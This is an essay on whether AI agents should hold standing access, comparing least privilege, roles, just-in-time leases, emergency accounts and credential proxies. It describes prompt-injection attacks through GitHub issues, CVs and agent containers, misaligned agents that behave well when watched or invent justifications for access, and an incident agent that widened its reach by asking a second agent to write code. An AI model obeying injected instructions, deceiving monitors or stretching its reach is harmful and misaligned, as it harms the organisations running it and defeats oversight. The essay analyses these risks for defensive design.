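# Should AI agents hold standing privilege? Least privilege, ghost administrators and the limits of one-time configuration

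## What standing privilege is and why AI agents raise the question

Standing privilege is access to files, databases or services that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. With standing privilege, an administrator who changes a database's settings only twice a month can still change them at any time. Security engineers have argued for decades about giving such access to people and ordinary software. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, have reopened the argument. Many of them get their access once, at set-up, and keep it, while their work changes from one request to the next.

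A *principal* is any person, program or agent to which an organisation can give permissions. A *permission* is an allowed operation on a particular resource, so reading one code repository is one permission and writing to the same repository is another. A *grant* is the decision to give a principal one or more permissions, and a *credential* is the token, key or certificate that lets its holder use those permissions. Someone who steals a credential can therefore use the permissions behind it without having been granted them.

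A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a host, a surrounding program that gives it a list of tools and a description of each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The user asks for something, the model writes a structured call (the name of a tool and the values to pass to it), the host runs the call, and the result goes back to the model, which may then make another call. The service that receives the call also receives a credential and checks whether the credential permits the call, but it has no record of what the user originally asked for.

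An AI agent sometimes acts in the user's name with the user's own credential, and sometimes uses a credential that belongs to an identity the organisation created for it. In both cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), the credential's scope is usually fixed when it is issued, and the part of the agent that plans its work has no information about that scope.

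In the paper's running example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, a site where software developers store and share code. Its user signs in with a "classic" access token, which carries broad rights over repositories. The token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user can reach 25 repositories, and each tool on each repository counts as one permission, the token carries roughly 1,000 permissions and the task uses two.

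A token that could only read that one repository would have been enough. But then the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the next request may concern a different repository. The narrow token suits the work for a few minutes and then blocks it. A broad token avoids this problem, but it nearly always grants far more access than the current task needs.

### How much access, and for how long

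The broad token breaks the rule of *least privilege*, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The rule is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason concerned accidents as much as attackers, since a program that goes wrong can only damage what it has access to. They added that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unintended interactions between them, and fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. In their view, a design that violates any of the eight principles may have a problem and deserves careful review, but the review may conclude that the problem does not matter.

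Least privilege has two dimensions, scope and time, and most people think only of the first. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) defines scope as how much a principal can reach and time as how long it keeps that reach. The explainer was written for IBM, which sells access-management products. The two dimensions vary independently, so a key that never expires may read only a single repository, while an administrator's login with broad access may lapse after fifteen minutes. The 1975 wording covers time as well as scope if "the job" means the piece of work in hand, since a privilege that was necessary until noon is no longer in the least set at one o'clock. If "the job" means a post somebody holds for years, it is much less clear that anything has to expire.

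Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why permissions are harder to handle when they change over time. A system that expresses a fixed set of permissions is relatively easy to design, they wrote, but letting running programs request changes to those permissions adds a great deal of complexity. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is working on it, letting the person finish may leave sensitive data exposed, but cutting the person off at once may wreck the work. Even whether a user can open a file is less simple than it appears, because it depends on whether that user could change the rule about the file, and on whether the user could change the rule about who may change that rule. Similarly, the real reach of an agent that can ask for more access includes whatever it could get by asking.

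### Why organisations settled for roles

Organisations mostly fitted permissions to posts rather than tasks. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally described this approach. A role is a set of permitted operations attached to a function in the organisation. In a hospital, for example, doctors can prescribe drugs, while pharmacists can dispense them but not prescribe them, and neither can pass these rights on to a colleague at will.

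Roles were attractive because they made permissions easier to administer. A role's permissions change slowly, whereas people come and go, so the administrator adds one membership when a nurse joins and deletes it when the nurse leaves. Without roles, a hospital with 300 nurses who each need 40 permissions would have 12,000 separate entries to keep correct. NIST credits this saving with making roles the predominant model of advanced access control.

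Ferraiolo and Kuhn endorsed least privilege, but in their version a user should have no more privilege than is necessary "to perform a job", and the procedure starts with identifying the user's job. "Job" now plainly means the post a person holds. A nurse's role has to include the access that any shift might require, so most of that access goes unused on a given afternoon. Standing privilege is therefore how roles normally work, and organisations that adopted roles accepted some unused access to get a system they could run.

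Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, objected that the usual approach to access control was passive. The system checks that a permission exists and, if it does, lets the holder use it any number of times, regardless of the work under way. Permissions are therefore turned on too early or too late, and probably stay on long after the work has finished. An administrator could in theory follow every task and switch permissions on and off by hand, but they dismissed this as error-prone and impossible.

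They proposed to automate it. In their model, an authorisation works like a signature on a paper form. It switches on a set of permissions, each with a period of validity and a limited number of uses, and a permission switches off when it reaches its limit. They already called these "just-in-time" permissions. The scheme depends on someone writing down the logic of the workflow beforehand, which is reasonable for a sales order, but a general-purpose agent makes up many of its steps as it goes.

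### Just-in-time access and zero standing privilege

*Just-in-time access* is access that a principal receives when a task needs it and loses automatically afterwards. Badman and Kosinski describe the usual sequence. A person or program requests access to a specific resource for a stated time, usually with a reason. The system verifies the requester's identity, and then either a human approver or a written policy decides. Which one decides depends partly on the requester, since a person can often wait for an approver but a program that asks thousands of times a day cannot. If the request is approved, the *issuer*, the service that hands out credentials, provides a *lease*, which is a grant with a fixed end time.

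The system can take the access back in several ways. It can lend out a shared administrator's account and change the password afterwards, create a temporary account and then delete it, or switch on extra rights for an ordinary account and then switch them off. Emergency requests generally follow a separate route that skips the approver and raises an alarm.

*Zero standing privilege* is the strictest form of this: no principal keeps elevated permissions between tasks. Lasting access is still allowed if it is not elevated. An agent could, for example, keep read access to its own project's documentation if everybody agreed that this was not an elevated permission. Badman and Kosinski treat the difference between just-in-time access and zero standing privilege as one of degree. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP) Vendor Myths vs Reality* is stricter. It says that most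 vendors only move a user temporarily into an existing role, whereas true zero standing privilege requires creating the privilege for the occasion and removing it after use. It still concedes that some shared accounts with privileged access will always be necessary for configuring cloud systems and recovering from emergencies.

Badman and Kosinski credit the term to the research firm Gartner, which published the report *Remove Standing Privileges Through a Just-in-Time PAM Approach* in 2019. PAM is privileged access management, the market for products that guard powerful accounts. In passages that Virkkula (2019) quotes in *Gartner: standing privileges in IT are a risk*, Gartner argued that a privileged account remains a risk even when such a product manages it, because the account and its powers still exist. Gartner predicted that zero standing privilege would cover 40% of privileged access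 activity by 2022, up from 10%. Virkkula was writing for SSH.COM, a vendor that the report listed, and Remediant (2019), another vendor that the report cited, announced the report in a press release. Both companies sold products to reduce this risk, which does not make Gartner's argument wrong but helps explain how quickly the phrase spread.

The idea is older than the name. A year before Gartner's report, *Enforcing Zero Standing Access* (Kumar and Shin, 2018) described how Microsoft ran its data centres with no privileged access for any user by default, and offered customers a product that did the same. An undated post by their colleagues Clarke and Sharma uses the phrase "zero standing access" for the Office 365 service. A Microsoft engineer who has to troubleshoot a customer's data there must request access, and approval comes with a machine-generated password and a time limit. In December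 2018, Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Privileged Access Management* forecast a broad shift from long-term to just-in-time access.

The Microsoft texts are about human administrators who rarely need elevated access and can wait for it, but a busy agent might need it every few minutes.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Frequency is one reason agents raise the question afresh. Another is that outsiders can trick them. A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that somebody induces to use its authority on the wrong person's behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, but users did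 not. University of Texas lecture slides explain the failure. A user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checks whether the compiler may write there, the check succeeds, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the system and its user, and the check did not distinguish between the two.

*Prompt injection* does something similar to a language model. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard to prevent because a language model does not inherently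 distinguish between instructions and data. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

The GitHub assistant shows how standing privilege increases the harm a hidden instruction can do. Strangers can write issues on a public repository, and the assistant has to read their text to summarise it. While reading, it holds 16 tools with write access, none of which it needs for the summary. An instruction hidden in one issue could lead the assistant to use anything the token permits, as in a reported attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite. With a read-only token for that repository, the assistant could still have been fooled, but it could have done very little for the attacker.

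Taking the broad token away creates a problem when the next task needs to write, and people who agree on everything above disagree about what to do then. Some would abolish standing privilege for agents and issue new access for each task. They warn that an agent with an administrator's reach and almost no oversight becomes a "ghost administrator". Others would let an agent keep its access between tasks, provided its owner has set firm limits on what that access can ever include. Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent has a small permanent baseline and can get temporary extensions that cost it something to request and hold. A fourth group thinks all three approaches limit the wrong thing, because the danger lies in what an agent can do by combining several permissions that look harmless individually.

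## The case for giving agents no standing privilege

People who want to abolish standing privilege for agents start from the ways an agent differs from a human administrator, as a feature on the Australian technology news site iTnews does. A human administrator logs in, works and logs off, and each login is a chance to demand a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. An agent runs continuously and cannot answer that kind of challenge, so a thief needs only its credential. The credential is often a long-lived key, so a copy stolen today may still work in six months. The agent also acts faster than any person can review, so a security team reading its logs will probably discover damage only after it is done. The writer concludes that least privilege is no longer enough, because agents' speed and scale turn "even minimal persistent access into immediate risk", and that the goal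 must be zero standing privilege.

The missing login challenge and the long-lived key support that conclusion better than speed does. Both are good reasons to make credentials expire. Speed is mostly a reason to limit what a credential can do, since a fast agent may need only a few seconds of access to cause harm.

Agents never log off, which counts slightly against the proposal, because removing access between tasks helps only if there is time between tasks. Suppose the GitHub assistant needs to write to a repository for 20 minutes twice a day. With a standing token, a thief could use that write access during any of the day's 1,440 minutes, and leases would cut this to 40. But if the assistant repairs builds in the same repository all day, leases would barely reduce the time a thief could use the access. Any benefit would then have to come from giving each task a narrower credential than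 one token that covers them all.

The word "minimal" is also stronger than what other abolitionists recommend in practice. Lei (2026), in *AI agents are turning “always‑on” access into a ghost admin problem*, agrees that even minimal persistent access "can be too much" for an agent, but advises moving towards just-in-time access for sensitive operations, wherever the tools allow it. Walker and Han (2026), in *Zero Standing Privilege for AI Agents*, place agents on a spectrum of privilege and treat an assistant that only retrieves documents as a very different risk from agents further along it. All three work for Saviynt, a company that sells software for managing identities and access. They seem to oppose mainly lasting access to things that matter, which is also what the usual definition of zero standing privilege rules out.

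### The survey behind the argument

The iTnews writer supports the argument with a survey of 200 chief information security officers (CISOs). According to the feature, 86% do not enforce access policies for AI identities, and 5% believe they could contain a compromised agent. The writer says "we" conducted the survey and does not name a sponsor, but the same figures appear in nearly the same words in Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026), which the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders produced. The report lists 235 respondents, including chief information officers and other senior security staff as well as CISOs. All work for organisations with at least 5,000 employees in the United States or Britain.

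The survey asked whether organisations had formal policies on the identities and access of AI agents, and 14% of respondents said they had comprehensive policies and enforced them. Saviynt's 86% figure combines all the other respondents. Of the full sample, 36% had partial policies, 32% were still drafting them and 8% did not know. Only 10% had no policy and no plans for one.

The feature also describes its 17% figure in two incompatible ways. It first says that 17% of organisations govern "even half" of their AI identities like human users, and later that 17% govern AI identities the same way as human users. The first version is correct, because it matches the original report. (Another page of the report gives 19%, a difference well within the survey's 6.4-point margin of error.) The second version overstates how well organisations govern their agents, because a company that governs only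 60% of them like human users still counts towards the 17%.

The 5% figure measures confidence. Respondents answered multiple-choice questions, and nobody tested whether they could contain an agent. The iTnews writer calls it the most telling number in the survey because privileged access management exists to limit the *blast radius*, meaning the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach. That is a fair reason to care about containment, but the report has more direct evidence of trouble. It found that 47% of respondents had seen agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways, and a third had dealt with a security incident or near miss in the past year. It does not show how many of those cases involved access that an agent should already have lost.

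### How an agent becomes a ghost administrator

Hardly anyone deliberately creates the ghost administrators that the feature and Lei both warn about. An executive at JumpCloud, which also sells identity software, describes how they arise in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*.

A team wants to show that an agent is useful, and the quickest way is to lend it an existing service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The pilot succeeds and goes into production with its original token still active. The agent is given broader permissions for new tasks. Then the person who set it up moves to another post. Organisations have procedures for changing employees' access when they join, move or leave, but those procedures may never have covered an agent that somebody created inside another product. The agent keeps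 running with its existing permissions, and the business may depend on it by the time an auditor asks about it.

Each of these steps is reasonable at the time. In *Why AI Agents Should Never Have Standing Privileges*, Banerjee (2026), also writing for Saviynt, calls agents that outlive their projects "zombie agents". Three months after a project ends, its agent may still have the database access and keys it received on the first day. An attacker who takes over the agent gets all of it, and because the credentials are valid, the attacker's activity looks legitimate to most security tools.

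Agents that serve a whole department start out with more access than any one user. An article that the vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News describes a marketing team's agent with broad access to customer data, given so that it can help people in several roles. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks it to analyse why customers are leaving, and receives sensitive details about particular customers. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, but without an attacker. The logs attribute the query to the agent.

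Zero standing privilege would solve part of this problem. A lease on database access runs out even if everyone has forgotten the project, whereas an annual review works only if someone remembers to hold it. But an ownerless agent that can renew its own leases will keep its access much as before. An agent also needs an owner to decide when it no longer qualifies for access. ITPro's contributor therefore recommends that every agent have a named owner, a recorded purpose and access with a "shelf life".

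### One grant, from request to expiry

CrowdStrike, a security company that sells a product for zero standing privilege, explains the idea by separating eligibility from active privilege. An eligible principal may receive a permission if the conditions justify it, but does not hold it until then. Here is how that would work for the GitHub assistant if it could read issues but not write code when its user asked it to fix a failing build.

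The assistant identifies itself to the issuer and requests write access to one repository for 20 minutes, giving the build as its reason. A policy engine, a program that applies the organisation's written rules, evaluates the request. Banerjee says it checks what the agent is trying to do and how long it needs. CrowdStrike adds evidence of current risk, such as signs that the device or the identity is compromised. If the request passes, the issuer creates a credential that allows only that access and expires after 20 minutes.

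GitHub already supports something close to this. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a GitHub App can issue tokens that work only for named repositories and permissions and that expire after one hour. A 20-minute lease also needs either a proxy between the agent and GitHub or a way to check during use whether the issuer has revoked the token. The assistant writes its fix, and GitHub would block any write to a different repository. The issuer revokes the token when the assistant reports that it has finished. If the assistant crashes first, the token still expires. A stolen copy works only until the token is revoked or expires, so a thief could use it in the fifth minute but not the next morning.

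Stricter designs narrow agents' access further. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a system in which agents hold no standing write credentials, and each temporary credential covers one transaction that a signed contract specifies in advance. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets the goal that agents "never possess a credential at rest".

Short leases alone do not eliminate standing privilege. If the assistant's one-hour token renews automatically every 59 minutes, the assistant still has standing privilege, because it can write to the repository at any time, even when nobody has given it any work. CrowdStrike similarly says that approving a request and then leaving the access in place indefinitely only defers the problem. An organisation has to end each lease when the task ends, and renew it only if there is another task.

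Leases also cover only the credentials that the issuer knows about. The assistant reaches GitHub through a tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent and carries out its calls, and that server may keep its own token. The token may still work after the assistant's lease ends, so the assistant could still write to GitHub if it can call the server. Parkinson and colleagues guarantee the limits in their scheme only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, and they call this their most demanding assumption.

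A leased credential can still be misused before it expires. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for checking each of an agent's tool calls, observes that expiry and rate limits restrict when and how often a credential works but cannot distinguish a legitimate call from one directed by an attacker. Banerjee accepts this and wants a gateway that checks every action against policy before it runs. In that account, zero standing privilege covers the time between tasks, and the gateway covers the agent's actions during them.

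### How many organisations have adopted it

Vendors' own surveys suggest that very few organisations have eliminated standing privilege. CyberArk (2026), which sells privileged access management, surveyed 500 American practitioners and found that 1% had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access, while 91% kept at least half of their privileged access always on. Those figures cover all privileged access, including that of human administrators. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) covers non-human accounts specifically. The company, a competitor of CyberArk, commissioned a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries whose organisations were using or piloting AI. Asked how agents and other non-human accounts received access, 35% named long-lived credentials, 17% just-in-time authorisation and 8% ephemeral access, while one in ten did not know.

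Other surveys suggest that many organisations have not managed the easier steps either. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 33% of 202 enterprise IT and security leaders said their organisations set up agents with least-privilege access. The security vendor Cequence co-published the survey. *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld) reports that 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act, while the rest rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once. When something goes wrong, only 33% of the organisations that the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed change access policies in real time, while 49% disable the agent's identity or revoke its tokens.

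Relying on any one of these percentages would be unwise. CyberArk found that 45% of organisations apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people, which is hard to reconcile with Saviynt's finding that only 17% do so for at least half of their agents. The surveys used different questions and different respondents, and both companies sell products to fix the problems they reported. Still, both surveys found that standing access is normal and that full adoption of the alternative is rare.

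Most respondents to Delinea's survey agree with the abolitionists that standing access is risky, but doubt that they could run their systems without it. In the survey, 73% agreed that standing access for agents and other non-human accounts increases risk, but 74% called it necessary to meet expectations for uptime, and 59% of organisations said they lacked a viable alternative. The report calls zero standing privilege "the endgame" but says that standing access will probably remain the realistic baseline for most organisations. One of its experts, Gerald Auger, would count a simple inventory of standing access as a win.

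There is less evidence that removing standing privilege works. Banerjee cites a report by Teleport, another vendor, in which enterprises that gave AI systems excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those with tighter controls. Companies that are careless about permissions may well be careless about other things. Even if the permissions did cause the incidents, the comparison is about how much access the systems had, not how long they kept it.

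### An agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) makes the best argument for abolishing standing privilege, which is that an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in its context, however it reasons and however skilled it is at avoiding detection. The argument is hard to dispute because it is close to a truism, and it does not depend on survey evidence.

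The GitHub assistant might try to overwrite code when it is supposed to be summarising issues. It might have misunderstood the request, or be following an instruction that a stranger hid in one of the issues. It might also be misaligned, pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, and have learned to behave well whenever it detects a monitor. Monitoring software has to recognise all three cases, and an attacker needs only one phrasing that it misses. If the assistant has no write access, GitHub refuses the call in every case, and nobody has to work out why the assistant made it. Noyan therefore treats compromised and misaligned agents as one problem with one set of remedies.

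Withholding a credential protects only against misuse of that credential. Noyan claims only that an agent without the tool for web requests loses the most straightforward way of sending data out over the web. If the agent can still email outsiders, it can leak the same data that way.

The argument also raises a problem for the vendors' just-in-time process, which begins with a request from the agent. Noyan warns that a deceptive agent would invent justifications to obtain as many permissions as possible. Noyan's design therefore gives the agent no say. A separate classifier predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires from the user's description of it, and a fixed limit for each department caps the result. Banerjee's policy engine does take into account what the agent is trying to do, and if that information comes from the agent, a misaligned agent can lie. The argument fully supports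 the vendors' process only if their policy engines check requests against something the agent did not write.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) later tested the design on 100 requests from employees of a fictional company, weighting each permission by its risk and comparing the results with giving every task all 15. The departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier, which fits access to the task rather than the post, raised this to 84.4%. Noyan acknowledges that the measure is flawed because the score also rises when a task loses permissions it needs, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With both layers in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they required. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should keep such under-grants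 below 10%.

Those 23 tasks are the first objection to abolishing standing privilege. They fail unless somebody can ask for more access, and in long, unsupervised work that will usually be the agent. Once the agent can ask, the truism no longer settles the matter, because the organisation is protected only if the agent cannot *get* the credential. If the issuer approves any plausible request, a misaligned agent can get write access with one well-written sentence.

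Requesting access also requires a credential. The assistant has to prove its identity to the issuer before it has been given anything else, so this credential must persist between tasks. The credential may not open any repository itself, but a thief who copies it can request whatever the assistant is eligible for. The agent's owner therefore has to set a firm limit in advance on what the issuer will ever grant the agent. If that limit is tight enough to trust, it is fair to ask why the agent should have to keep giving up the access inside it.

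## The case for persistent access within fixed limits

Some agents have to act the moment something breaks, when nobody is awake to approve a request. For these agents, defenders of persistent access prefer to focus on setting a *ceiling*, a limit on the access an agent may ever hold, low enough that the owner could live with the worst the agent might do. They also argue that issuing credentials takes time, issuers break down, many older systems cannot accept short-lived credentials, and employees work around security teams that keep refusing their requests.

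### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs an agent of this kind, and *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes it in some detail. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and the company sells agents to other businesses, so the account is not neutral.

When a production system fails at 2 a.m., the engineer on call has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and document everything while looking for the cause. Anthropic gave much of this work to an agent with its own service account and three tools. The agent can read production logs, which contain no personal information. It can also use Slack to open the channel and run the incident process, and draft a Google Doc for the review afterwards.

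Anthropic's security team asks four questions about any proposed agent. What untrusted content does it read? What can it do, and on whose behalf? How much damage could it cause if it were misaligned? Can the team see what it is doing?

In this case Clinton's answer to the first question was "none". The agent reads only Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account. It can read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It cannot edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside services. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted incident channel. Every action also goes to the company's central security log, where anything unexpected would show up within minutes.

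The first answer seems the weakest. Clinton counts as untrusted anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, and production logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the address of a page they tried to open. If Anthropic's logs do this, a stranger could get an instruction to the agent without compromising anyone's account. The tight limit on the agent's access makes that risk tolerable, because the agent could do very little even if it obeyed the instruction.

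In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the cause in a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed. It had finished its assigned task before the human arrived. Staff later read its reasoning in the logs and found that it had considered whether to fix the problem itself. It could not write code, but a second agent on Slack could, so it asked that agent for a fix. The second agent wrote and submitted one, and a human reviewed it before it went to production.

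Clinton concludes that the controls worked. The agent stayed within its permissions, the conversation was in a channel people could read, and the one step that might have changed production required human review. Clinton estimates that the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. Anthropic now regularly uses this kind of exchange in its incident response. Clinton advises limiting what an agent can access and do, rather than relying on beliefs about the capabilities of today's model.

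The same events can also be read less favorably, because the agent's effective reach grew although nobody had granted it new permissions. Its permission to post on Slack let it have another agent there do whatever that agent would do on request, and the older model had never done this. The team's estimate of the worst outcome was therefore out of date, and staff learned this from logs after the event. The risk stayed small because a rule stopped the second agent from releasing its own code changes. Without that rule, the incident agent's three harmless tools would have amounted to write access to production.

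Anthropic engineers Martin, Cemaj and Cohen make a similar point about credentials in *Scaling Managed Agents*. They call narrow scoping an obvious precaution, but warn that it relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

Abolishing standing privilege would not have changed the outcome. The agent needed Slack to run the incident, so an issuer would have given it access exactly when it wrote to the second agent. The problem this episode exposes is setting a ceiling once and no longer checking it, which leases do not solve.

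### Delay, and the employees who avoid it

An agent that has to request a credential for each action must wait to receive it. In tests reported in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall rule change on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Creating the credential took only 46.7 milliseconds of the AWS delay. The broker spent another 85.3 milliseconds checking that the firewall had not changed since the approval, a useful precaution that is separate from issuing the credential.

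Checking permissions without issuing a new credential takes a similar amount of time. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a policy check before each tool call took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding the agent's own network delay. The calls themselves typically take 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

At these speeds, an agent that made 100 firewall changes in a row would lose about 14 seconds, which hardly matters. The volume of requests could be a bigger problem. In the broker's tests, AWS began refusing requests for temporary credentials when they exceeded 240 a second. An organisation would reach that rate with 2,400 agents each making a request every ten seconds.

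Those figures are for automatic decisions. When a person has to approve each request, the wait can be long enough that employees look for another way to get their work done. Clinton warns that refusing requests for agents produces "shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents to company systems without telling the security team. The company then has no record of what the agents do and generally no way to switch them off. Clinton says people go around security because the approved route is slow. Shadow adoption is plausible, though Clinton gives no figures for how often it happens.

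But this is an argument for a fast approved route, and lasting access is only one way to provide that. People are unlikely to turn to an unapproved tool if an issuer grants access in a fraction of a second and its policy permits what they need. Anthropic's own remedy was an internal platform where its compliance staff, who are not engineers, built agents that the security team could see. That remedy had little to do with how long access lasts.

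### When the issuer fails

Whether the issuer responds at all matters much more than a few milliseconds of delay, and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records two occasions when it did not. On 22 December 2025, a configuration change overloaded the service that gives administrators their roles just in time. For more than ten hours, some customers got errors when they tried to activate a role, although retrying sometimes worked. Active roles still expired on schedule, so these customers could lose access without being able to reliably regain it.

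The second failure, on 3 February 2026, was worse for software. For about six hours, programs in two American regions had trouble getting identity tokens. Microsoft had just repaired a different fault, and the backlog of delayed work arrived all at once and overwhelmed the identity service. Engineers added capacity twice without success, then had to remove all traffic from the service before it could recover. The outage affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. An agent responding to the first fault would have been requesting credentials at the same time as all the other programs.

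Expiry can also turn a short outage into a long one, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows. In October 2025 the AWS service that issues temporary credentials had two periods of errors, each lasting about an hour and a half. Redshift, the company's data warehouse, replaces machines whose credentials expire without being renewed. During the outage AWS could not start the replacements, so some customers' databases stopped answering queries. Engineers restored the last of them 28 hours after the outage began. Because of a separate fault, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with their central AWS accounts for about 90 minutes, but those who logged in through accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

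These are real problems, but standing permissions would not prevent every failure. In Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, ThousandEyes explains, the system that authorises every request crashed. An agent with standing permissions would have been blocked too.

Longer leases help agents that are already working. A twelve-hour lease issued just before Microsoft's December failure would have outlasted it. But an incident agent is normally idle until something breaks, so under zero standing privilege it would have no lease when the failure began.

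The designer also has to decide what the issuer does when it loses contact with the systems it depends on. *Sovereign Execution Broker* has the broker refuse every request if it goes five seconds without reaching the service that tracks withdrawn approvals. Otherwise an attacker could cut the connection and use a withdrawn approval. This is sensible for security, but it would leave an incident agent unable to act during a network failure. The paper acknowledges that the broker is a single point of failure, and that keeping it available takes a good deal of extra infrastructure.

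### Sealed emergency accounts

The usual compromise is an emergency or "break-glass" account, which has permanent power but which nobody uses in normal work. Microsoft tells its customers to keep at least two, with administrator rights that are always active and credentials that never expire. The credentials should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts should use a different sign-in method from ordinary administrators' accounts, so that one failure cannot disable both. Every use should set off an alert and lead to a review, and staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days.

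One of Microsoft's reasons for this advice is that just-in-time access can lock an organisation out of its own system. Suppose that every administrator has to activate the role before using it, that activation requires approval, and that nobody has named an approver. By default, the approvers are the administrators whose roles are already active. If no administrator's role is active, nobody can approve a request.

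In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines, and many organisations used emergency accounts to restart their systems. Flaster (2024) argues in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)*, written for CyberArk, that the damage could have been greater without these accounts.

Sealed emergency accounts are designed for people. They are secure largely because somebody has to open a physical safe to use them, which an agent cannot do. Giving an agent the same rights without the safe would create a ghost administrator. *Sovereign Execution Broker* keeps emergency credentials away from agents altogether, and its security proof depends on that separation. Administrators disagree about whether a program's identity should ever hold emergency administrator rights. Merill asked this question in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, and the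 817 votes produced no clear consensus.

So emergency accounts let an organisation recover from a failed issuer, but they do not let an agent carry out the recovery. An agent can usefully keep enough access to diagnose the fault and alert someone who can use the emergency account. Anthropic's three tools come close to this level of access.

### Systems that only understand passwords

Just-in-time access also works only if the system at the other end can accept a temporary credential. In 2024 Flaster wrote that most communication between machines still relied on credentials such as passwords and SSH keys, which are long-lived keys for logging in to servers. Some accounts cannot be deleted, including the "root" account with complete control that every AWS customer has.

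Newer systems have limits too. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* could get 60-second credentials from Kubernetes, but the minimum on AWS was 15 minutes. Some cloud services also cannot restrict a credential to, say, opening one particular port in a firewall. In *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, Okta therefore recommends zero standing privilege only "where feasible" and expects organisations to adopt it in steps. Okta sells identity software, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard this is.

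Google wants its staff to change production systems only through automation, "safe proxies" or emergency access that leaves an audit trail. Its engineers write that this requires extensive automation, safe new interfaces, and a resilient system for getting approval from several people. Few companies could build all that before deploying their first agent.

Some older systems accept only a permanent password, but something other than the agent can hold it. These systems therefore do not settle the debate, though defenders of persistent access sometimes treat them as if they do.

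### Credential proxies

A credential proxy is a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses, and adds the credentials to each request. Anthropic built one after finding a weakness in an early version of Managed Agents, its service for running agents. That version ran the code Claude wrote in the same container, or isolated environment, as the credentials. To get the credentials, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

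In the new design, the credentials stay in a vault outside that environment. To use a tool, Claude sends the proxy a request with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the matching credential in the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result. Claude can use the service for as long as the arrangement lasts without ever seeing the credential. The median wait for a first response also fell by about 60%, because Claude no longer had to wait for a container to start before beginning work. VentureBeat concluded from this drop that the secure version is also the fastest, but the figure doesn't measure the proxy's speed.

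*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in healthcare. An audit found credentials in start-up scripts, configuration files that any user could read, and the agents' working folders. A proxy now runs beside each agent and holds all its keys. It also limits how often the agent can make requests, where it can send them and how large they can be.

A proxy mainly prevents credential theft. Suppose the GitHub assistant reaches its repositories through a proxy that holds the old broad token. A stranger's hidden instruction could no longer make the assistant reveal the token, so the stranger could not use it from another computer next month. But if the proxy accepts every call that the token permits, the instruction could still make the assistant overwrite code in all 25 repositories.

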